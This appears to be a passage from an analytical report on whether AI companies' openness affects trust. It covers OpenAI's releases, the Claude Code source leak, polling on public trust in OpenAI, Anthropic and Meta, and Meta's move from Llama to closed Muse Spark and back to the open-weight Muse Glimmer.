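With so few answers, the difference between 75% and 69% is a single person, so the ranking matters less than the general finding that companies expected a return. One maintainer said his company would do the same work as before but expected a community to help it reach its goals. Several believed Meta had donated PyTorch, its software for building AI models, to defeat Google's competing TensorFlow, and one called the donation "a death knell". OpenAI's stated reasons for transferring AGENTS.md, adoption and long-term support, fit this pattern.

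The companies that cared about reputation mostly hoped to benefit from the Linux Foundation's. This motive was strongest among start-ups and firms with no standing in AI. A maintainer at one small company compared the foundation's name to a badge that gave a project instant credibility. OpenAI was already one of the best-known names in the industry, so it had little need of the foundation's reputation.

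In one interview, the creator of a project that began at Uber said that programmers at other companies avoid contributing to software controlled by a possible competitor because they "don't trust it as fully open source". Giving up control addresses that worry in a way that a licence alone cannot. The effect may be narrow, however. Osborne cites research finding that after Meta transferred PyTorch, chip makers contributed more, Meta contributed less, and total activity did not rise.

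Osborne measured what donors hoped for, but did not ask developers, job applicants or investors whether a donation had improved their opinion of a company. He discloses that he was a contractor for the Linux Foundation at the time. The maintainers who responded may also have been more satisfied than those who did not.

OpenAI's early history is better evidence about recruitment, because its reputation for openness helped it hire its founding team despite lower pay. But those researchers wanted to publish their work, and free programming tools would not have satisfied that desire.

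Osborne noted that, as of 2024, companies had released many AI models but had not transferred any to a neutral foundation. OpenAI has since given up control of a text format, but gpt-oss remains entirely its own project.

### The Claude Code leak

Anthropic sells Claude Code, a coding assistant similar to Codex. Its source code was secret until 31 March 2026, when Anthropic accidentally included a source map in version 2.1.88. This file of about 60 megabytes let programmers reconstruct the original code, and copies of the code spread quickly on GitHub.

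Anthropic responded with a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the US law that copyright owners use to have copies removed from websites. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories, including the first copy of the leaked code and every fork connected to it. Some developers complained that they had lost legitimate forks of Anthropic's own public repository. Anthropic then withdrew the notice for all but one repository and 96 forks, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*.

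Anthropic was entitled to protect its code, and it corrected the notice. Still, the episode made the difference between the two companies clear. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, joked that he had just discovered his team's code had been public for 11 months without anyone telling them.

### Whether the tools justify the name

Manton Reece, an independent developer who runs the blogging service Micro.blog, thought the leak showed that OpenAI deserves its name. In *OpenAI got its name right*, Reece (2026) argues that people should judge the company by its developer tools and by how easily anyone can use its models, and that it is more open than Anthropic on both counts. He cites Codex's public code, gpt-oss, a free version of ChatGPT that needs no account, and OpenAI's hiring of Peter Steinberger, who created the open-source AI agent OpenClaw. Anthropic did not let customers use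 their Claude subscriptions with outside tools such as OpenClaw.

Reece's deeper worry is that AI will concentrate power, and he would prefer the leading company to be one that spreads access widely. He concedes that OpenAI's lead and its attempt to build everything could also be a form of concentration.

His argument depends on "open" meaning that AI's benefits are shared, which is close to the meaning OpenAI used against Musk. But OpenAI also promised in its 2016 tax return to share its capabilities, and researchers complain that it no longer does. They could read all of the Codex tool's code without learning anything about how OpenAI trained the model behind it. Widespread access to free ChatGPT accounts doesn't give them that information either.

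Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic is also the wrong test of integrity, because OpenAI can be more open than Anthropic and still be much less open than it led people to expect. Anthropic did not start with a promise of open research in its name, so its secrecy about Claude Code broke no such promise.

OpenAI also gave up little by publishing the Codex tool, because it earns its money from the models, and a better free program brings them more customers. Claude Code had been available for about two months when OpenAI released the tool, and a company trying to catch up gains more from outside contributors than the leader does. An insincere company could easily have made the same choice for these commercial reasons.

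Reece has a point against this last objection. The rush to copy Claude Code suggests that programmers saw value in the design of such a tool, and OpenAI had let competitors study the design of its own tool for almost a year. Anthropic had the same incentives to win over developers but kept its code closed. The release is therefore slight evidence of OpenAI's willingness to share, though releasing a model that customers were paying for would have been much stronger evidence.

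### Did the open licence win users?

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that Codex had over 2 million weekly users, three times as many as at the start of the year. The tool's code had been public under the same licence since April 2025, so something else, such as better models or new features, must explain why the growth came when it did, even if some users liked the licence. The count also covers all of Codex, and many people who use it through an app may not know that any of its code is public.

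To test directly whether the open licence attracts developers, researchers could ask those who had tried both assistants why they chose one. They could also count how many people run the Codex tool with another company's model, which is easy only because the tool's code is open. Total user numbers cannot separate the effect of the licence from that of the model's quality. In Mozilla's survey on open models, developers mostly complained about practical matters, and there is little reason to expect them to choose coding assistants on principle.

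Reece acknowledges a feeling among developers, awkward for his own side, that Anthropic's people are "the good guys", who care about safety and don't want advertising. He considers it mostly a feeling. If he has described the mood correctly, Anthropic had the better reputation for goodwill even though its coding tool was closed, and a year of public code had not won OpenAI the same reputation.

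## Public trust in OpenAI before and after its open releases

Reece was describing a mood when he wrote that developers see Anthropic's people as "the good guys". Psychology experiments suggest that people think less of someone who claims a virtue and then falls short of it. Polls of how Americans rate OpenAI show little sign that the general public noticed either its retreat from openness or the release of gpt-oss.

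### How people judge a false claim to virtue

Jillian Jordan, Roseanna Sommers and two colleagues at Yale ran five online studies for *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017). In the first, 619 participants read stories about possible misconduct, such as a student cheating on a take-home chemistry exam, and rated how trustworthy and likeable one character was. Participants thought better of a character who condemned the misconduct, but only when they did not know how that character behaved, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*. They treated the condemnation as evidence of good conduct. In the second study, condemning a bad act improved a character's reputation more than stating outright that they did not do it.

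The later studies measured what happens when this evidence turns out to be false. Participants thought less of a character who illegally downloaded music after condemning it than of one who did so after denying it. But they judged "honest hypocrites", who condemned an act while admitting that they sometimes did it, no worse than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. Admitting to a different, equally serious offence did not help. Participants therefore disliked characters for gaining a good name by misleading people, rather than for contradicting their words with their deeds.

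OpenAI's founding promise also gave it a good reputation in advance, including among the researchers it wanted to hire. Under Jordan's theory, a laboratory that had never mentioned openness would have lost less trust by keeping the same models secret. The comparison is loose because her participants judged individuals who condemned other people, whereas OpenAI made a claim about itself.

OpenAI's founders might have avoided the problem by saying publicly in 2015 that they expected to share less as AI improved. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (2023) suggests that this would also have had a downside. In six studies with 3,545 people, speakers who said that lying is sometimes acceptable, and behaved accordingly, could face greater social penalties than hypocrites who said it never is. OpenAI might have attracted fewer recruits if it had promised openness only for as long as it was useful.

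People judge companies in a similar way. Tillmann Wagner, Richard Lutz and Barton Weitz found in *Corporate Hypocrisy* (2009) that people thought a firm more hypocritical when its statement of principle came before the conflicting behaviour, as OpenAI's did, than when it came afterwards. Wagner, Korschun and Troebs found in *Deconstructing corporate hypocrisy* (2020) that both deception and mere inconsistency make a firm look hypocritical. Even someone who accepts that OpenAI never meant to mislead anyone could therefore see it as hypocritical.

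### Whether an apology helps

Kim and colleagues, who argued that people give one dishonest act more weight than an honest one, also tested how an accused person can recover trust. They showed 200 students, most of them graduate business students, a filmed job interview with an accountant whose previous employer had accused her of filing a tax return that understated a client's income. In half of the versions she was accused of not knowing the tax rules (a failure of competence), and in the other half of understating the income on purpose (a failure of integrity). She then either apologised and promised that it would not happen again, or denied responsibility.

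The students rated her integrity on a scale from 1 to 7. The first two columns of ratings come from a separate pilot group of 71 students.

| Accusation | Before the accusation | Just after it | After an apology | After a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know the rules | 5.3 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| Broke the rules on purpose | 5.1 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 4.4 |

An apology for ignorance fully restored the students' belief in her integrity, but not in her competence. An apology for dishonesty did little, and a denial worked much better. *Denial outperforms apology* (Fuoli et al.) reports that later experiments have repeatedly found the same pattern.

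In a second experiment, 444 students also learned the result of an official investigation. When it found the candidate guilty of deliberate falsification, they rated her integrity about equally low whether she had apologised (2.6) or denied it (2.7). But they were much more willing to hire her if she had apologised (4.1) than if she had denied it (2.8). So people may agree to deal with someone whose integrity they still doubt.

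OpenAI has tried both responses. In 2024 it denied that "Open" had ever meant publishing its science, and in 2025 Altman said that the company had been on the wrong side of history. His phrase presents the closure as a strategic mistake, a failure of competence, which people forgive more easily than a broken promise. Kim and colleagues point out that the candidate's tax return was the same in every version, so the students' trust depended heavily on the reason they were given for it. Because nobody disputes that OpenAI closed its models, the second experiment is the closer match. If its results apply to companies, neither response will restore much belief in OpenAI's integrity among people who think it broke a promise, but Altman's admission may make them more willing to use its products.

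Those experiments tested how words affected students' trust in a stranger. Kim and colleagues left open whether organisations can repair trust better through actions, such as adopting new rules or creating oversight committees, than through words. Giving away a model is also an action, and polls are the nearest thing to a test of its effect.

### The Harris reputation ranking

The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks corporate reputations in the United States each year. For the latest edition, according to Axios (2026), the survey company Harris Poll asked 6,226 Americans in December 2025 which two companies "stand out as having the best reputation today" and which two have the worst. The hundred companies named most often, for good or bad reasons, went on to a second survey of 18,523 people between 13 February and 3 March 2026. Respondents rated companies they were at least somewhat familiar with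 on dimensions including trust, character and business trajectory, and Harris combined the ratings into one score. About 325 people rated each company.

OpenAI entered the ranking in 2024 in 68th place, with a score of 71.8, according to Axios' *X vs. Nvidia* (2024). Axios reported that it was 68th again in 2026. Public opinion of the company may still have changed between those years. Sherwood News' *Which companies have the best and worst reputations according to Americans* (2026) reported that 77 companies scored higher than the year before and that 22 had not been on the 2025 list, so a company could improve its score and keep the same rank.

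Harris also changed the dimensions of reputation it measures. Axios (2025) lists nine in that year's survey. In 2026 Harris removed growth, innovation, values and good causes, and added relevance. Harris reports that this moved company scores by only 0.1 points on average, but the effect could be larger for a company known mainly for innovation.

The partisan gap in OpenAI's rating changed far more than its rank. Republicans rated the company one point higher than Democrats did in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The average gap among the ten best-rated companies of 2026 was 2.3 points, according to The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026).

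A rough calculation shows that this change is too large to be due to chance. If 120 of the 325 people who rated OpenAI were Republicans, 120 were Democrats, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on the difference between the parties would be about 5 points either way. Chance could therefore easily explain a gap of one point but not a gap of 12.

The Harris Poll (2026) attributes the reversal to Democrats' worries about lost jobs and concentrated power, and to the Trump administration's enthusiasm for AI. It does not mention openness as a cause, and there is no obvious reason why the release of gpt-oss would have pleased Republicans and annoyed Democrats.

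The Harris score also measures reputation as a whole. Someone who thinks ChatGPT is excellent but OpenAI is untrustworthy might give the company the same score as someone who thinks the reverse, so the overall ranking is weak evidence of whether people think OpenAI has integrity.

### Morning Consult's question about trust

Morning Consult, another American polling company, asks about trust more directly. Its daily surveys ask how much people trust a brand "to do the right thing". Net trust is the share who answer "a lot" or "some" minus the share who answer "not much" or "not at all". Respondents can also answer "don't know / no opinion". The question covers goodwill and integrity better than a general reputation score does, although respondents may still be thinking of how well the product works.

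*The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives results for ten AI brands, four of which matter most here. The shares are percentages of American adults in March and April 2026, and the last column gives the change in net trust between April 2025 and April 2026.

| Brand | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Net trust | Change over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 38 | 15 | 47 | +23 | +6.0 |
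| OpenAI | 32 | 23 | 44 | +9 | −2.2 |
| Meta AI | 38 | 30 | 32 | +8 | −5.0 |
| Anthropic | 17 | 9 | 73 | +8 | +1.4 |

More Americans trusted OpenAI than distrusted it, but trust in it had fallen slightly over the year that included the release of gpt-oss. OpenAI was also among the 55 most distrusted of the roughly 3,200 brands that Morning Consult tracks, after Laughlin adjusted for how many people had heard of each brand. Artificial intelligence was the tenth most distrusted of 198 categories.

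### A difference-in-differences estimate

The fall of 2.2 points might have had nothing to do with OpenAI, because trust in most AI brands fell over the same year. A method called difference-in-differences tries to remove such shared movement. The analyst takes the change in the group that did something new and subtracts the change in a comparison group that did not:

*estimated effect = (OpenAI's change in net trust) − (average change of the other AI brands).*

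The other nine brands changed by an average of −1.3: Gemini +6.0, Anthropic +1.4, Apple Intelligence +1.2, Microsoft Copilot −0.6, DeepSeek −1.5, Character.AI −2.5, Meta AI −5.0, Perplexity −5.4 and xAI −5.5. OpenAI changed by −2.2, so the estimate is −2.2 − (−1.3) = −0.9, or about one point worse than the average of its competitors.

This result depends heavily on Google's Gemini, the only brand with a large gain. The other eight fell by an average of 2.2 points, the same as OpenAI, so the estimate becomes zero when Gemini is excluded.

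Both figures are well within sampling error. Morning Consult's monthly samples range from 700 to 5,000 people per brand in each country. If Laughlin compared a single month in each year, the margin of error on OpenAI's change would be about 3 points either way with the largest sample and nearly 8 with the smallest. The averages for the other brands also have sampling error. Trust in OpenAI appears to have moved roughly in line with trust in other AI brands, and this survey could not have detected an effect of a point or two in either direction.

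### Why the estimate cannot isolate openness

A difference-in-differences estimate measures the effect of gpt-oss only if trust in OpenAI would otherwise have changed as much as trust in the other brands. That assumption is not believable for this year because so much else happened to OpenAI. It released GPT-5 two days after gpt-oss. Later that month, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT, and other lawsuits followed. In February 2026, OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT. At the end of that month, it agreed to supply its models to the Pentagon for classified work, hours after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

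Each of these events probably reached more people than two downloadable models. Some may have raised trust among one group and lowered it among another. Morning Consult found that Democrats' average net trust in the ten AI brands fell from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while Republicans' stayed near 18. A brand whose customers are mostly Democrats would have lost more trust than others even if it had done nothing.

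The comparison group is also poor. DeepSeek and Meta had released open weights, so their results do not show what happens to a company that stays closed. Other brands had their own scandals and successes. A cleaner comparison would need several companies similar to OpenAI that had neither released a model nor suffered a crisis that year, and no such group exists.

Even if nothing else had affected trust in OpenAI, a national survey would probably have missed the effect of gpt-oss, because the release interested mainly programmers. In a hypothetical case where 2% of adults heard about it and their net trust rose by 20 points, a very large gain, the national average would rise by only 0.4 points.

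Results from other countries support the same conclusion. OpenAI released the same models to everyone on the same day, yet over the year net trust in ChatGPT rose by 11 points in Indonesia and 9.9 in India, and fell by 1.4 in the United States and 6.5 in Australia. Something other than the release must explain most of the difference. Laughlin notes that the decline is concentrated in rich English-speaking countries.

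### The boycotts of 2026

Some customers left because they distrusted OpenAI. In early 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Its organisers objected mainly to a large donation that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had made to a pro-Trump political group, and to US immigration authorities' use of OpenAI's technology. The Pentagon agreement then brought the campaign many more supporters.

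Secrecy about models was not one of the campaign's main complaints. Many people who left ChatGPT moved to Anthropic's Claude, which was just as closed, and Claude topped Apple's American chart of free apps that weekend. If they had cared most about openness, they could have chosen one of the many products that run on open-weight models. The boycott is better evidence of distrust in OpenAI than a survey answer, because leaving takes some effort. But people distrusted the company's politics and its choice of customers.

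### Anthropic and Meta

If openness strongly affected public trust, Meta should have had a better reputation than Anthropic. Meta had given away its Llama models for years, while Anthropic had never released the weights of a Claude model.

The Harris results show the opposite. In 2024, when Llama was the best-known family of open-weight models, Meta scored 59.6, about 12 points below OpenAI. Axios' *Americans don't trust social media companies with AI* (2024) reported that Americans trusted companies known for AI more than those known mainly for social media. Anthropic first entered the ranking in 2026, in 15th place, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Its score differed by only one point between Republicans and Democrats, even though it had angered the administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. That dispute peaked while Harris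 was still interviewing people.

Anthropic's lead looks much smaller in Morning Consult's poll, where its net trust was +8, the same as Meta AI's. The two polls differ partly because Harris counts only people who say they are familiar with a company, and far fewer people know Anthropic than Meta. Among Morning Consult respondents who had an opinion, about 65% trusted Anthropic, 58% OpenAI and 56% Meta AI. The few people who know Anthropic may also be unusual, since they probably follow technology news more closely than average, and some may know of the company only through its stand against the government, which they admired.

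The comparison rules out a large effect of openness on public opinion of an AI company. It can't rule out a small one, because people judge Meta mostly on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta might have scored even lower without Llama. Anthropic never promised to publish its models, so its good result fits Jordan's theory that people judge silence less harshly than a false claim. But the result fits several other explanations equally well, including the company's dispute with the Pentagon and the quality of its products.

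### General trust, use and name recognition

Several large surveys cover trust in AI companies as a group, and some cover use of ChatGPT. They differ in whom they asked about and how they define trust.

| Survey | What it asked | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | How much confidence people have in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly" | 8% "a great deal" or "quite a bit" (August 2024) | 8% (February 2026) |
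| Gallup | Whether people trust businesses to use AI responsibly | 31% "a lot" or "some" (2025) | 27% (2026) |
| Morning Consult | "In general, how much do you trust AI, if at all?" | 27% not at all (August 2025) | 36% (May 2026) |
| Pew | Whether people had ever used ChatGPT (2025), or ever use it (2026) | 34% (early 2025) | 44% (February 2026) |

Pew Research Center (2026) interviewed 5,119 adults, so its unchanged 8% is fairly reliable. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found the sharpest fall among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%. Gallup's question covers all businesses that use AI, including banks and shops, so the decline Gallup found may have little to do with the companies that make AI models.

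Use of ChatGPT rose while confidence in the companies stayed low. Pew worded its two questions about ChatGPT differently, which probably hides some of the increase, because more people have tried a product than still use it. People can evidently find ChatGPT useful without believing its maker is responsible, much as the students in Kim's experiment were fairly willing to hire a candidate whose integrity they doubted.

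Many people do not know the companies behind AI products. In *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) asked 2,187 registered voters which companies on a list they had heard of. OpenAI was familiar to 74%, Anthropic to 47% and Meta to at least 92%. Only 1.8% claimed to know Moros, an invented company, which indicates that few respondents chose names at random.

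In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 90% of 1,690 adults said they had heard of "ChatGPT (OpenAI)" when given a list of AI tools and models. The two surveys sampled different groups, but the 16-point difference suggests that a fair number of people know ChatGPT and not OpenAI, as OpenAI's own brand survey also suggested in 2023. Democrats were 10 points more likely than Republicans to know OpenAI, and people with postgraduate degrees were 20 points more likely than those with no education beyond high school. The people most able to notice the gap between OpenAI's name and its conduct are therefore not typical of the public.

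### Did any poll ask about openness?

None of these polls asked whether OpenAI is open, whether it had kept its founding promises, or whether releasing gpt-oss changed anyone's opinion of it. Morning Consult came closest to asking about honesty. It showed people 16 favourable and 16 unfavourable statements about American AI companies. Only 13% agreed that the companies are upfront about the limitations and risks of their products, and only 12% that their leaders are generally credible and trustworthy. No statement mentioned open-source software, published research or access for outside scientists.

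In a Verasight survey, 89% of respondents said companies should have to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and the same share wanted independent evaluators to review those systems before release. These answers show that people like the idea of outside checks, but not that they think worse of a company that refuses them. Respondents also give up nothing by agreeing to a rule in a survey.

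Verasight also asked why AI companies propose regulations for their own industry. Only 9% thought the companies mainly wanted to protect the public, while 43% thought they mainly wanted to benefit themselves. Given this distrust, much of the public might well see the release of a free model as self-interested too, though nobody has asked them.

### A survey that would answer the question

Researchers could find out with an experiment inside an ordinary survey. They would divide respondents at random into four groups:

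- people in group A read nothing about OpenAI's history;
- group B reads about the promises of 2015;
- group C reads the same text and then learns that OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights and GPT-4's design;
- group D reads everything that group C reads, and also learns that OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025.

Everyone would then answer separate questions about competence, goodwill and integrity. For integrity, they might rate how far they agree that "OpenAI keeps to the principles it has stated". Because the reading material is assigned at random, lawsuits and party politics would affect all four groups equally.

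The difference between groups B and C would measure how much closing damaged trust, and the difference between C and D would measure how much the release repaired it. The share repaired is (D − C) / (B − C). If the average integrity ratings were 5.0 in group B, 3.5 in C and 3.8 in D, the release would have repaired 0.3 of a loss of 1.5, or 20%. Group A would show how much of this history people already have in mind. If its ratings resembled group B's, the closure would have done little harm to trust among people who had not been told about it.

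With about 400 people per group, such a survey would usually detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, which psychologists conventionally consider small. The total of 1,600 is slightly smaller than Verasight's June sample. Verasight used that sample for a simpler experiment, in which half the respondents read that a proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders and half that it came from "a Senator". Support was 64% with his name and 69% without it.

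Researchers should run the experiment separately on developers and AI researchers, who had the most reason to rely on OpenAI's promise. They could also give some respondents the same history under an invented company name without "open" in it. If those respondents were more forgiving, the name would be part of the reason OpenAI lost trust, as Walid Magdy implied when he said he would not mind the secrecy of a company called ClosedAI.

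An experiment in which researchers told people about a release would measure how they react to being told, but most people would never otherwise hear of it. To measure the effect of a real release, pollsters would have to ask the same people the same questions before OpenAI announced its next open model and again after its release, and ask whether they had heard of it.

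## Meta: from Llama to closed models and back

OpenAI closed its models in stages over about five years, while Meta did so in a single step. From 2023 to 2025 Meta gave away Llama, a family of language models that were often the strongest anyone could download, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, urged the rest of the industry to do the same. In April 2026 Meta kept the weights of its new flagship model private. Four months later it was publishing weights again, so developers who built on Llama have seen the company withdraw openness and then offer it again on different terms.

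### An open laboratory inside Facebook

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, opened its AI research laboratory, FAIR, in December 2013. It was run by Yann LeCun, a New York University professor who had pioneered neural networks for recognising images. LeCun has said he made open publication a condition of taking the job. FAIR needed academics, who wanted to publish, and its researchers routinely released papers and code, including PyTorch.

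In May 2022 FAIR released OPT-175B, a language model the same size as GPT-3. It gave the weights to researchers who applied for them, though not for commercial use. OpenAI had refused to release GPT-3's weights two years earlier. FAIR also published the engineers' logbook, which recorded crashed machines and restarted runs.

Even then Meta did not release everything. In June 2023 it announced Voicebox, which could imitate a person's voice from a two-second recording, and kept the model and code private because of the danger of misuse.

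### Four generations of Llama

Meta offered the first LLaMA to researchers in February 2023. Within about a week someone had posted the files on the message board 4chan, and hobbyists were soon running the smaller versions on laptops. Meta could not get the files back, and in July it released the next generation to almost everyone.

| Release | Number of weights | Main limits in the licence | Withheld |
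|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, February 2023 | 7 to 65 billion | Approved researchers only; no commercial use | Training code |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | 7 to 70 billion | Companies with over 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission; nobody may use the output to improve other language models | Training code, data sources, a 34-billion version |
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | 8 to 405 billion | Same user limit; models trained on the output must have names that begin with "Llama" | Training code, data sources |
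| Llama 4, April 2025 | 109 and 400 billion | As for Llama 3.1; no licence for people and companies based in the EU | Training code, data sources, the largest model, Behemoth |

The user limit in Llama 2's licence affected only a few very large companies, such as Google and Apple, that might have used Llama to compete with Meta. The ban on using Llama 2's output to train non-Llama models affected more people, because developers often train a small model on a larger one's answers.

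Meta called all of these models open source, which the Open Source Initiative disputed. From Llama 2 onwards, it said only that the training text came from publicly available sources. Authors suing Meta later obtained internal messages showing that employees had downloaded books from LibGen, a pirate library. Those downloads gave Meta a legal reason to be vague about its sources.

### Zuckerberg's case for giving models away

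Zuckerberg published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* in July 2024, on the day Meta released Llama 3.1. He compared AI with operating systems, where the free Linux had displaced the closed versions of Unix that large companies sold. He argued that developers want to control their own models, keep their data private and avoid depending on one supplier. He also argued that open models would be safer because more people could inspect them.

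Zuckerberg was frank about what Meta stood to gain. Apple's rules for iPhone apps had constrained Meta for years, and he did not want another company to control the technology Meta's products would depend on next. He wrote that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue because Meta, unlike OpenAI, did not make its money by selling access to models.

This makes the essay more believable but the releases weaker evidence that Meta can be trusted. By Zuckerberg's account, giving Llama away cost Meta no sales, so it did not show that Meta would give up revenue to stay open. His reasoning also depended on Meta's business staying the same.

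In April 2024 Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had not committed to releasing everything, and that Meta would stop if a model's abilities changed so much that publishing it became irresponsible. Probably few of the developers who read his essay's title knew about the podcast.

### What Llama's users thought they were getting

The best evidence about those developers comes from r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run language models on their own computers. It is named after Meta's model, but its members discuss every model they can download. For *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023, shortly after Meta released the first LLaMA, to January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

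There were too many posts to read closely, so the researchers used software to group them by meaning. It produced 56 topics, of which they judged 23 relevant. They took the most-discussed posts in each of these, discarded those about closed models or computer troubleshooting, and kept 134, of which 55 were about openness and adoption and 79 about how members build things together. (The paper also gives the sample size as 124.) One researcher then labelled the themes by hand and discussed the decisions with the rest of the team.

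Members disagreed about what "open" meant. Lee and colleagues call those who wanted to protect the established meaning of "open source" purists, but the purists also disagreed with each other. Some demanded the weights, code and training data, so that others could rebuild the model. Others pointed out that software licences had never required a program's icons or artwork to be open. They put weights in the same category, so they asked only for the code that runs a model. That standard is looser than the Open Source Initiative's, and a company could meet it without releasing a model.

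Pragmatists cared about what they could do with a release. Hardly any of them could afford to retrain a large model, and one called the source of a language model "economically useless" compared with the weights. They thought Meta's licence limits were harmless, since few individuals or ordinary businesses would ever reach them. One asked the critics to be more grateful, saying Meta didn't owe anyone its models.

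They also had practical reasons for running models at home. One member worked with therapy patients and could not send their records to an outside company. Others had seen a supplier change a model without notice and break their work. One calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest online service. But members complained that installation was difficult, and found closed models better at languages other than English and cheaper for very long documents.

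The finding most relevant to trust is that members knew Meta had commercial motives and accepted them as long as companies kept investing in open models and both sides gained. They described Meta's strategy as "commoditizing the complement", which means making something free to increase the value of what the company sells. Some members also made money by adapting models for businesses.

These users knew Meta withheld the data and discussed it at length, so they were not simply victims of open-washing. They relied more on Meta's interests than on its integrity. That is a reasonable way to deal with a large company, but it does not protect them when those interests change.

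The study has several limits. People who objected to Llama's terms, or who were content with ChatGPT, had little reason to join a forum about running models at home. The researchers chose the posts with the most comments, which favours arguments over quiet agreement. The 5,647 people in the sample were 9.2% of everyone who had commented, and half of them commented only once. The method identifies members' views but doesn't count how many people held each one, so it can't show whether pragmatists outnumbered purists. The data also end more than a year before Meta closed its flagship model, so they only describe what members thought of the bargain while Meta was keeping it.

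### Llama 4 and the turn to closed models

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and it disappointed people. *Life After Llama* recalls critics' allegations that the training data contained answers to benchmark questions. Meta denied this, but it had submitted a specially tuned, unreleased version of the model to a popular ranking site. Meta never released the largest version, Behemoth.

In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. It made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer and recruited researchers with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. LeCun left at the end of the year to start his own company.

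Zuckerberg changed his tone in a July 2025 letter about "personal superintelligence", meaning an AI beyond human ability that works for one individual. He wrote that the technology would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" (text in MacDailyNews, *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg*, 2025). Nolan (2025) focused on that phrase in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*.

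Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's new laboratory, came out on 8 April 2026. People could use it in Meta's app, and selected partners could try the API. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* called it Meta's first model without open weights. That is true of Meta's main language models, but Meta had already withheld the weights of Voicebox and others. Quartz, citing Bloomberg, reported that Muse Spark's design and code would stay private. By July Meta had still not published the number of weights, the network's architecture or a full account of the training data, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Muse Spark (Meta AI)*. OpenAI had been equally secretive about GPT-4.

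Safety concerns do not explain the decision well. Quartz reported that a Meta executive conceded the model trailed rival products in some abilities. Other companies had also already released strong models with open weights, and six months later Meta published the weights of an improved version. However, Meta gave that version extra safety training first, and may not have had the training or the release rules ready in April.

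The commercial explanation is simpler. Muse Spark was Meta's first model in some time that could compete with the leading ones. Meta soon offered it to developers through a public API, and in August it launched a coding assistant, Muse Code, to rival those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Zuckerberg had argued in 2024 that Meta could afford to give models away because it didn't sell access to them, but by the summer of 2026 it did.

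According to *Life After Llama*, Meta's move to closed models worried developers, many of whom had built projects on Llama. The anonymous blog Intelligibberish called the move a betrayal, arguing that Meta's best claim to trust in AI had been sharing its work. However, Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) noted that users' reception of the Llama family had been middling. It also reported that on launch day, Zuckerberg said the Muse family would include new open-source models.

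### Muse Glimmer and a second manifesto

Zuckerberg kept that promise on 10 August, when Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that runs on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), the model would normally need about 55 gigabytes of memory, but Meta reduced that to under 20, mainly by storing each weight in four bits. In Meta's tests, it beat similar-sized models from Google and Alibaba on half of two dozen benchmarks.

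Meta licensed Glimmer under Apache 2.0, which is more permissive than any licence it had used for Llama and has no user limit or rule about names. Outsiders can change Glimmer as they like, but they cannot repeat its training, because Meta used text generated by its closed Muse Spark models.

On the same day, Zuckerberg published *The Future is for Everyone*, a 6,500-word essay in which he asked who will have access to superintelligence and whether a few institutions will control it. He proposed three principles: individual empowerment as the source of prosperity, invention as AI's main purpose, and a "balance of power as the foundation of safety". He wrote that it is "inherently problematic" to claim that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power is safe. He also argued that most other laboratories build AI for companies and governments, so if they lead, institutions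 will gain at individuals' expense.

Zuckerberg also asked Washington to reduce obstacles to open models and speed up the construction of power supplies. On distillation, he defended the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe" (ABC News, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model*, 2026). The Trump administration had promised to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models.

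Meta also committed to having its board, not Zuckerberg, approve the safety criteria for releasing models and check that the company met them, according to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence*. This is better than leaving the decision to one person, but Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so he can choose the board.

Several critics dismissed the essay immediately. 404 Media called it "deranged" and a defence of Meta's own practices, and Fortune (2026) reported that others found it fantastical. A reply, *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, made a better argument, accusing Zuckerberg of offering a false choice between an elite controlling superintelligence and Meta giving it to everyone. Governments could also require independent audits, make companies liable for harm, regulate risky uses or pay for public research. The reply adds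 that Zuckerberg once spoke just as confidently about the metaverse, Meta's virtual world.

The false-choice argument is right about the essay's logic. Publishing weights does spread power, because nobody can switch off a model that runs on its user's own machine. But it is one of several ways to do so, and it works only for the models a company publishes.

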